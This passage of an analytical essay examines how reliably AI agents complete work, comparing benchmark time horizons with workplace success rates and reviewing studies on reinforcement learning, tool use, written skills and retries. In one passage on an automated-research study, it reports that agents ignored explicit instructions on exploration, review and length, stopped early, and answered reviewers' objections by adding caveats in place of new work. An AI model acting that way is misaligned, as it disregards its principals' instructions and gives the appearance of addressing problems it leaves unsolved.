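How fast the people are probably matters most. METR's times are for skilled engineers who are new to the project, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates were based on OpenAI's own staff, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's engineers 160 minutes. OpenAI's gap would then shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3.3, and Google's from 41 to about 4.

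The benchmark estimate of nearly nine hours could also be too high, because it comes from applying the five-point rule to a model's index score and not from a measurement. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 4 hours, based on METR's chart. Newer models are presumably better, but if the true figure were still 4 hours, the gap would shrink by a factor of 2.2. If experts are also ten times as fast, the remaining gap would be a factor of 1.5, well within the error of these estimates.

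Impossible requests have an especially large effect at high success rates. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. To estimate this effect, we can assume that some share of OpenAI's requests at every length was impossible, remove those requests from the published success rates and redraw the curve.

| Share of requests that were impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
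|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

Even if a fifth of the requests were impossible, correcting for them would make October's horizon less than three times as long, which can't explain a factor of 33. Naam's figure also already allows for impossible requests. But the horizon grew by only 30% between March and October if every request was possible, and more than doubled if 20% were impossible. A fixed share of impossible requests can therefore hide much of an agent's improvement, so Naam's claim about slow growth is less secure than his claim about the current level.

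Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. They probably keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong, so its success rate on all their work would be lower than the published one and the gap would be wider. The effect may be the opposite for short tasks, because a researcher may do an easy ten-minute job herself rather than explain it, and hand over only the awkward ones.

A change in these choices can look like a change in the agent's ability. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that such a change might explain part of the rise since March. In its September post, OpenAI noted particular growth in technical help and monitoring runs, which have the highest success rates listed above. Suppose an agent did only monitoring, at 79%, and serving code, at 25%. If monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of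 its tasks, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no change in ability. But to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, monitoring would have to grow from nothing to about 40% of the work, so the agents have probably improved as well.

The effect of different definitions of success is harder to estimate. METR's automatic checks may pass work that a colleague would send back, which would make the benchmark horizon too long. OpenAI's classifier may be too strict or too lenient. If it misclassified 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true success rate of 87.5% would be measured as 80%.

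| Possible explanation | Assumption | How much of the 33-fold gap it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff work faster than METR's engineers | Up to ten times as fast | A factor of up to 10 |
| The benchmark estimate is too high | 4 hours instead of nearly 9 | A factor of 2.2 |
| Some requests were impossible | 10% to 20% of them | A factor of 1.6 to 2.7, for which Naam has already made an allowance |
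| Researchers choose what to hand over | They keep the hardest work | None; the true gap would be wider |
| Definitions of success differ | Unknown | Unknown |

Measurement could therefore explain most of the gap, but only if company staff are close to ten times as fast. If they are three times as fast and the benchmark estimate is right, a factor of 11 remains. Timing OpenAI's staff on a few dozen of METR's tasks could settle much of this.

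Naam goes too far when he calls the benchmark charts wrong, since they may be accurate for the tasks and people they describe. But the workplace figure is more useful to an employer, even if staff speed explains the whole gap. Giving an agent a task saves the time the firm's own staff would have spent on it, which is 16 minutes in this case, no matter how long a newcomer would have taken.

Naam also treats the short horizons as evidence that superintelligence is not imminent. This inference is weaker, because an agent that often fails can still speed up research if its users can tell which attempts worked. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. In a survey there, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model.

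METR's investigation of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work probably accounts for most of the speedup. Naam cites two economists who think increased spending explains much of it. Whatever the cause, a large reach may be enough to accelerate research, but a firm needs a large envelope before it can stop checking the work.

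### Complete pieces of work

Some newer benchmarks try to better reflect real work by using tasks that resemble whole professional jobs. The Vals Index combines agents' results on finance, coding, legal and tax work, and weights each sector by its share of the American economy. Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. The weights bring the mix of sectors closer to that of the economy, but they don't add workplace problems to the tasks, such as a colleague forgetting to send a receipt. An employer also can't tell from an average of 68.9% which tax jobs an agent always gets right.

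A model can also score very differently on tests of similar work. Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. It solved only about half of the tasks in Google DeepMind's internal test. The internal tasks may be harder, but a manager who had seen only the public score would have overestimated how many of them Argon could solve.

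Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a complete research job. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents those questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

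AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that two papers written by AI agents were both rejected, and that the researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviews of their drafts raised many of the objections the human reviewers would later make, the agents mostly added caveats instead of doing new work.

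They also ignored explicit instructions on how long to explore, how often to seek a review and how long the paper could be. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Since neither ran out of budget, a larger one might not have changed the result.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. There was also no human comparison, as in METR's experiment on designing evaluations. If we treat the two papers as independent trials of one kind of task, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%, at 95% confidence. That is just enough to put such research outside an envelope with a threshold of 80%, but the agents' success rate could still be 5% or 50%.

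Long unattended work can also go well. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) describes an 11-hour unsupervised run in which Argon made two improvements to a Google software package that Google accepted. One cut the overhead of preparing long sessions by about 40%, and the other cut the package's loading time by 21%. Google chose to publicise this single run, so it shows that the agent can do such work, but not how often it would succeed. Speed is also easy to measure, so the agent could get quick feedback on each change, unlike the agents writing research papers.

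## How training moves the boundary

Quick feedback helps an agent while it works, and developers use the same kind of feedback to train it. If a program can check the result of a task, a model can attempt the task thousands of times and become a little more likely to repeat whatever worked.

Training can make an agent reliable at a task it used to get right only sometimes, or let it succeed at a task it had always failed. Suppose an early version of the office agent gets expense claims right 30% of the time and never works out import duty correctly. Training then raises its success rate to 95% on expense claims and 5% on import duty.

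| | Success rate | pass@64 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims, before | 30% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| Expense claims, after | 95% | over 99.99% | 66% |
| Import duty, before | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Import duty, after | 5% | 96% | under 0.01% |

The expense claims were already within the agent's reach, so pass@64 hardly changes, but they have now entered its envelope at a threshold of 95%. Import duty has entered its reach, though the firm wouldn't notice because the result is still wrong 19 times out of 20. The change matters for later training because the most common method can directly improve the agent's performance on a task only if the agent sometimes succeeds at it.

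### Learning from checked results

That method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a piece of code with tests to pass. In a widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training software goes through these steps for each task:

1. It has the model make a group of attempts, say 16, with enough randomness that they differ.
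2. It checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. It compares each reward with the group's average to get the attempt's "advantage".
4. It adjusts the model so that the words in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

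where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets a strong push. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. The same is true if all 16 succeed.

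Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of G independent attempts contains at least one success and one failure:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate, p | Groups of 16 that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

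If a model succeeds at a task 1 time in 1,000, only about 1.6% of groups of attempts contain a success it can learn from. Learning therefore concentrates on tasks that the model gets right some of the time, at the edge of its present ability.

The bottom half of the table shows why a strict reliability threshold is hard to reach through training. Once the agent succeeds at a task 99% of the time, 85% of groups provide no further training signal. Larger groups help, but finding each remaining failure still takes about a hundred attempts.

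An agent may still learn a task it almost always fails, because practice on one task can improve its performance on another. If practice on three-step problems raises its success rate on ten-step problems from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it succeeds often enough to start learning from the ten-step problems directly. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

### Whether practice extends reach

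*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training on maths, programming and visual problems. The maths experiments used open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

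In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition maths problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 43 problems.

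A made-up example with two problems shows how training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Before training, a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Afterwards, it solves A 95% of the time and B 0.05% of the time. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56% because it now has only a 12% chance of solving B in 256 tries. The change helps a firm whose agent gets one try at editing a ledger, but hurts a mathematician who has a program that can check 256 candidate proofs.

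Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the untrained models could already produce all of the trained models' solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest with 30 problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The trained one solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the untrained model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the untrained model had not solved. They also found that the untrained model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

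The researchers' own comparison of six training algorithms suggests that training doesn't have to shrink reach. On the 821 test problems, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the untrained model's pass@256, by at most 0.6 points. On an easier test, all six did. These gains are too small to show that reach grew, but the results suggest that most of the loss came from how long or how hard the researchers trained the model.

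The training also left most reachable problems well short of reliable, even though making reachable problems more reliable is what it does well. With each of the six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the untrained model's pass@256.

### What many attempts can and can't show

These arguments depend on pass@k for large k, which can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. They also found the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing,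 so lucky guesses can't explain the whole result.

Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%. If training lowers the success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. The problem will then usually look unsolvable, although the model still solves it about once in 1,000 attempts. Similarly, a "newly solvable" problem may be one whose success rate rose from 0.01% to 1%. Pass@256 doesn't reliably detect solutions that turn up less than roughly once in a few hundred attempts, so it can't show that a solution was absent before training.

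So the dispute about whether training adds "new" abilities is partly about where to set k. The difference between a 0.01% and a 0% success rate rarely matters to someone deciding how to train or use an agent.

### Longer training

Some researchers replied that the training had been too short. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, argues that earlier experiments usually stopped after a few hundred steps, before models had time to develop new strategies. ProRL trained for longer and periodically reset parts of the training process. Its gains were clearest on synthetic reasoning tasks the original model did badly on. But in Yue's experiment, reach shrank steadily between steps 150 and 450, so longer training there would have had to reverse that trend.

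Yao and colleagues propose that it can, because training has two stages. They calculate how much an update changes the score that determines a word's probability:

expected change = η π(v) [ (1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u) ]

Here π(v) is the current probability of word v, A(v) is its advantage, the sum covers all other words u, and η sets the size of the update. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, a word the model almost never picks gets almost no update, even if its advantage is large. As π(v) approaches 1, the factor (1 − π(v)) approaches zero, so a word the model nearly always picks stops gaining.

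The paper illustrates this with a model that has only three possible actions: a familiar good one, a rare but better one, and a bad one. At first the model mostly picks the familiar and bad actions, so the familiar one becomes more likely at the expense of the bad one, while the rare one's probability stays about the same. Reach may shrink during this stage. Once the familiar action dominates, it sets the group's average reward. When the model then picks the rare action, it earns more than that average, so the rare action becomes more likely and the familiar one less likely.

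The illustration doesn't quite establish the researchers' claim. The rare action wins only because it has a higher reward, but two correct solutions to a maths problem both get a reward of 1. Yao and colleagues reply that other terms in the update can make rewards effectively unequal. More importantly, the familiar action already succeeds, so the model can do the task from the start. The example shows how a model might replace a decent habit with a better one. This could expand what the model can do if some harder problem can be solved only with the better habit, but the example contains no such problem.

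Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, using both ordinary GRPO and a version that learns only from attempts with below-average rewards. The second version makes bad attempts less likely, which spreads their probability over all the alternatives instead of concentrating it on one success. It also avoids reinforcing mistakes within successful attempts, which ordinary GRPO does because it rewards every word. For example, if the model writes faulty code twice and then solves the problem by algebra, ordinary GRPO makes the faulty code more likely too.

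On the 2025 AIME, the model solved 14 of the 30 problems within 256 attempts before training, 14 after ordinary GRPO and 20 after the modified version. By the pass@k standard, the modified version expanded what the model could solve, with no outside help, but the gain is only six problems. On the 2024 contest, both trained versions solved 22 problems and the untrained model solved 20. The study also reports that ordinary GRPO reduced pass@256 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 100% to 90.6%. Random guessing among ten options would also score essentially 100% in 256 attempts, so this drop is weak evidence of lost knowledge.

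### Practice at the edge

The training data of most models is not fully known outside the companies that built them, which makes it hard to tell a new ability from an old one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on made-up word problems that each required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

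On problems of up to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. The model occasionally solved problems of 11 to 14 operations, so these were at the edge of its ability. Training on them raised pass@128 on problems of the same length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not produce these gains.

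The experiment shows that practice on tasks at the edge of a model's ability can also improve its performance on tasks beyond that edge. An agent needs this kind of carry-over to take on harder tasks without new teaching. Zhang and colleagues think the experiment also settles the dispute. In their view, studies such as Yue's found no growth because they tested maths and programming, which the models had already seen often, while the studies that found growth used unfamiliar tasks at the right difficulty.

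Difficulty alone can't explain why the results differ, however. In Yue's experiment, the untrained model solved 67% of the training problems at least once in 256 attempts but only 10% on a single attempt. Many of the problems must therefore have been at the edge of its ability, yet training still shrank its reach. The explanation must then be that the model was already familiar with the material, which nobody can check for models whose training data is secret. The small models' problems were also far more uniform than real work. Adding a twelfth operation to an eleven-step sum is a more predictable change than moving from expense claims to import duty.

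All of this evidence comes from open models that are small by today's standards, and mostly from questions with a single answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that training in which a model acts, sees what happens and tries again might lead to new strategies. The growth in METR's time horizons shows that successive models can do much more, but developers change the original training, the data and the reinforcement learning together, so the growth doesn't show which of these changes expanded what the models can do.

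### Helping with tasks that always fail

A developer can give a model a little help with problems it can't solve, instead of waiting for practice to carry over. Cai and colleagues did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, repeating a three-step process three times. First, each model attempted every training problem up to 256 times, to show which ones it solved easily, rarely or not at all. Next, it trained on 20 to 43 worked solutions that a stronger model had written for problems near the limit of its ability. Then it practised with GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but still solvable some of the time.

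This curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across three maths tests, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases where a model had failed a test problem 256 times, 226 became solvable. Another 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

Ordinary GRPO had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. It raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME by 24 points, more than the curriculum did, and lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 by 18 points. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always expand or always shrink the set of problems a model can solve.

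Some of this study's numbers may be unreliable. Its tables contain conflicting values for some results, such as 63.9% and 46.1% for the same model's pass@1 on MATH500. Some scores from before training are also oddly low. A DeepSeek model built for reasoning solved only 15% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 50%. A test condition, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered the DeepSeek model's score. If so, part of its improvement could come from learning to work within that limit.

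According to the study's title, curriculum reinforcement learning can extend ability beyond the original model, but the stronger model's worked solutions may have contributed much of the gain. The main comparison includes the original model, ordinary GRPO and the full curriculum, but no model that received only the worked solutions. The study is therefore good evidence that a few dozen examples combined with practice can extend what a model can do, but weak evidence about the effect of practice alone.

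Other methods use less outside help. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to break hard problems into simpler questions, rewarding it when those questions led to at least one correct solution. When a second copy did badly on a problem, it tried again with the questions as hints. The researchers then trained the second copy to produce the successful solutions without the hints.

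Hints of this kind raised pass@k on maths problems even before the second copy was trained. This suggests that the model already had the necessary knowledge but had trouble combining it. An office agent might likewise know how to convert currencies, read receipts and match dates, yet fail to reconcile the expenses from a foreign trip until someone lists those steps. More specific hints produced larger gains in pass@1, and more abstract ones produced larger gains in pass@k.

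For agents that work over many steps, a developer can also shorten the task. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report by Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes restarting an agent partway through a correct solution when all its attempts have failed. If the agent still fails, it starts closer to the end. As it improves, it starts earlier and has to do more of the task itself. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of ten stages correctly. Its chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%, but if it starts after the eighth stage, its chance of finishing is 25%. If it makes attempts in groups of 16, the share of groups with at least one success rises from under 2% to 99%.

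### Adding skills that are missing

Reinforcement learning doesn't work if the model lacks the skills a task requires. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and several universities, reports a clear case. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory where an agent has to carry out experiments. The model almost never succeeded, even after extensive reinforcement learning. After it had learned from expert demonstrations, it succeeded 18% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised its success rate to about 38% after 150 steps and 60% after 240. The demonstrations taught the model enough for reinforcement learning to improve it, though it remained far too unreliable for most employers.

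Distillation, or training on a stronger model's solutions, can do the same on a larger scale. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It outperformed the original model at every number of attempts, including the large numbers at which models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the original. But distillation requires a model or a person that can already do the task.

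Developers can also add material before reinforcement learning, through mid-training. The model continues to learn by predicting text, but from a narrower selection closer to the tasks it will practise. Zhang and colleagues compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Models were most reliable on problems at the edge of their ability when most of the computing went to mid-training, and did best on the hardest problems when most of it went to reinforcement learning.

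The same researchers measured how much prior exposure to a setting, such as a zoo or a school, a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve longer problems there. They trained models on long problems in one setting and only two-operation problems in another, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of all lengths in both. When the two-operation problems from the second setting made up 1% of the original training data, the models learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations, but at 0.1% or less they didn't. The models could combine long reasoning from one setting with basic facts from another only if they already knew those facts.

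If real agents behave the same way, a firm with unusual forms or jargon should make sure the agent's training has included at least some simple examples before paying for practice on difficult ones. The 1% figure probably won't carry over. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes a little about almost everything, and 1% of it would be an enormous amount of text about import duty.

### Transfer to tasks outside the training

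Developers can't train an agent on every task it will meet, so the size of its envelope depends heavily on how training on some tasks affects its performance on others. Liu and colleagues measured this in four text-based environments: SciWorld, ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding products in an online store) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle on a grid). They started from the model that had learned from demonstrations, trained it in one environment at a time, and tested it in all four.

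| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training raised the success rate in the practised environment by 20 to 61 percentage points and lowered it in every other environment. The model forgot some of what it knew, and what it learned did not make up for the loss in those other environments.

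Success could fall even on tasks that resembled the training task. ALFWorld's household chores and SciWorld's laboratory tasks both involve moving through rooms and handling objects, yet training on ALFWorld almost halved the model's success on SciWorld. Training on the abstract box puzzle reduced it less. Similarly, an agent trained on one kind of office paperwork may not be better at a similar kind.

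Liu and colleagues think two other properties explain the pattern. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban did the least harm elsewhere, and both environments gave the agent a lot of text to process at each step and required long plans. ALFWorld gave it about half as much text, and WebShop required less planning. The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this, so they tested it more directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw in about half of the training attempts.

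Adding distracting details to WebShop training raised success in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the starting model's 21.9%. Success in SciWorld and Sokoban also rose but stayed below the starting model's. The details helped much less when the model was trained in ALFWorld or Sokoban instead. Having to ignore distractions seems to make training less specific to one environment, but it mostly reduces the performance lost in other environments and rarely produces a gain over the starting model.

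Training an agent in one field can improve its performance in others that share a lot with it. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, training in any one of maths, code and science tends to help with the other two, because all three are common in models' pretraining data. Training in abstract logic, which is rarer in that data, hardly helps in other fields. The study also cites experiments in which training only on very hard maths problems improved results on those problems but made performance collapse on much simpler programming tasks.

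The obvious remedy is to train on many more environments at once. *AgentOmnia* generated 5,018 simulated environments with about 52,000 tasks, in areas from shopping to office administration. It used them to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. On the harder part of the paper's own benchmark, the success rate rose from 9% to 37%, and the model improved in 76 of 90 areas of work. Its average across that benchmark and three built by other groups rose from 23% to 42%.

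These are the developer's own figures, and its benchmark classifies tasks the same way as its training data, although the team removed duplicates. The three outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of transfer. In Liu's results, training on one environment at a time made the agent worse elsewhere, whereas here training on thousands together improved the agent on tests it hadn't practised, which suggests that breadth matters a great deal. However, the two studies used different models and methods, and simulated work in a familiar area is less foreign to an agent than a box puzzle is to a household robot.

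Even after such broad training, a firm can't tell from the average which tasks the agent does reliably, and in 14 of the 90 areas the agent didn't improve at all.

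## How tools, written instructions and computing budget move it

A firm that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can give the agent a new tool, write instructions for it or pay for more attempts. Any of these can bring a task into the envelope without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Tools

A tool helps most when it replaces an ability the model is weak in. The two-ability agent described earlier had a 42% chance of keeping the stock count correctly. Suppose the firm adds a program that keeps the running total. The agent then only has to enter each delivery as it arrives, which lowers the task's demand for tracking from 3 to 1. By the same soft-minimum formula, the agent's chance of success rises to 83%.

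Other tools supply information. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates changes that help a system use what it already has from changes that give it something new. If two expense claims look identical in the agent's files but the firm has already refunded one by phone, the agent will treat them alike and get at most half of such cases right, however long it reasons. Access to the phone records removes that limit. Liu also proves that a system with more possibilities open to it can do worse than its predecessor on the same budget. The proof uses a constructed case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

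In 2024, METR measured how much a better scaffold could raise an agent's success rate on 195 moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training had already raised GPT-4 from 5% to 30% in a simple scaffold with two tools. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, file editing and vision. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. Together, these changes raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a poor scaffold could easily make a model seem less capable than it is.

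METR tentatively concluded that agents are hard to improve dramatically once their developers have trained them well, though it had tried few techniques and expected substantial room for improvement. The additions it made to agents were also general-purpose. More recent experiments give agents instructions for a particular kind of task, and some of the gains are much larger.

### Skills written by people

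A written skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference documents, that an agent loads when needed. A skill for the office agent might explain how the firm treats trips that mix business with holiday and include a script that matches receipts to the card statement.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, three times with human-supplied skills and three times without. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

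In one task, the agent had to use American streamflow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised a statistical method and succeeded in 1 of 54 runs. With a skill that specified the probability distribution government hydrologists use and included code to fit it, they succeeded in 37 of 54. The models could presumably already fit a distribution but didn't know which one to choose. The 69% success rate is far below a 95% threshold, but it is an average over 18 agents, and some may have done much better.

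Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7 points. When Li and colleagues read the records of such runs, they found that some skills had led agents to use needlessly heavy methods or to avoid better ones they would have used unaided. Very long skills hardly helped, but only five tasks had them.

The benefit of skills also depended on the scaffold. Skills raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 36.0% to 60.8% in Google's own scaffold and from 33.8% to 52.8% in OpenHands, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, but GPT-5.5 did not.

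A firm will probably see smaller gains than these. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most studies also hand-pick the right skill for each task, while an agent at work has to choose from whatever its owner has installed. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which the rate of correct choices fell from at least 96% with a library of 16 to 32 skills to 78% with 128 and 64% with 256.

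### Skills the agent writes for itself

It would be convenient if agents could write these skills themselves. Li and colleagues had three agents write skills for each task, then gave those skills to a new session that attempted the task.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
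| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. The researchers examined a dozen runs closely and found that the agent never opened the skill in ten of them, so bad advice in the skill doesn't explain the failures among those ten. In another run, the agent used up the time meant for the task writing the skill.

Some of the advice was bad, though. One skill stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and two runs followed it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The benchmark's checker later accepted the millimetre reading too, so even this failure is debatable.)

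Other studies are more encouraging. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 tasks, chosen so that an agent would mostly fail them without a skill. The agent succeeded 10% of the time with no skill, 75% with skills written by people, and 27% to 31% with skills written by models, depending on the method. A bad skill can't lower a 10% success rate by much, which may be why the results differ from those of SkillsBench.

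In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write skills (written instructions) from records of an agent's past work, then tested the agent with those skills on new tasks of the same kind. The skills raised the success rate in 75% of the combinations tested and lowered it in 25%. A model that was good at a task wasn't necessarily good at writing skills for it. GPT-5.4 did best on the spreadsheet tasks but wrote the least helpful skills for them, while the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most helpful.

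Outside feedback seems to matter more than further self-review. When Zhong and colleagues let a model revise its skills for office software by reviewing its own work, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When the model could instead question a "teacher" with access to the human-written skills, accuracy kept rising through four rounds.

An automatic check can also provide the feedback. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents' first drafts of skills changed their SkillsBench scores by between −6 and +2 points. When agents could revise a skill up to five times, running the task's official check after each revision, they scored 22 to 25 points higher than they did without skills.

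However, each revision also gave the agent another attempt at the same task. With GPT-5.5, 24 of the 52 tasks that failed with the first draft succeeded within five rounds of revision. An agent with a 12% chance of success on each retry would complete about as many in five tries without learning anything. An older revision method with the same limit led to only 17 successes, so the content of the revisions probably does matter. But the results don't show that the revised skills would help with later versions of the task.

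### More attempts and a checker

Retrying alone can help. The office agent deletes duplicate supplier records correctly 60% of the time. If the firm runs it on five separate copies of the supplier list and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

The firm then has to decide which copy to keep. If it picks at random, its chance of a correct list is still 60%. To do better, it needs a checker, such as a program, another model or a person, that can distinguish a good result from a bad one.

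Suppose the checker accepts every correct list but also lets through a fraction b of the wrong ones, and the firm keeps the first list it accepts. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the firm ends up with a correct list is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

where p is the agent's success rate on one attempt.

| Wrong lists the checker accepts | Correct after 5 attempts | Correct with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
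| None | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 93% | 94% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| All | 60% | 60% |

With a checker that misses one error in ten, even a million attempts won't bring this task into the envelope at a 95% threshold. The firm would do better to improve the checker until it misses fewer than 8% of errors. That may be hard, because a program can easily find duplicates the agent left behind but may not detect that the agent deleted a genuine supplier.

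Whether the attempts fail independently matters as much as the quality of the checker. If the agent always fails on the same 40% of supplier lists and succeeds on the rest, five attempts at each list with a perfect checker still succeed only 60% of the time.

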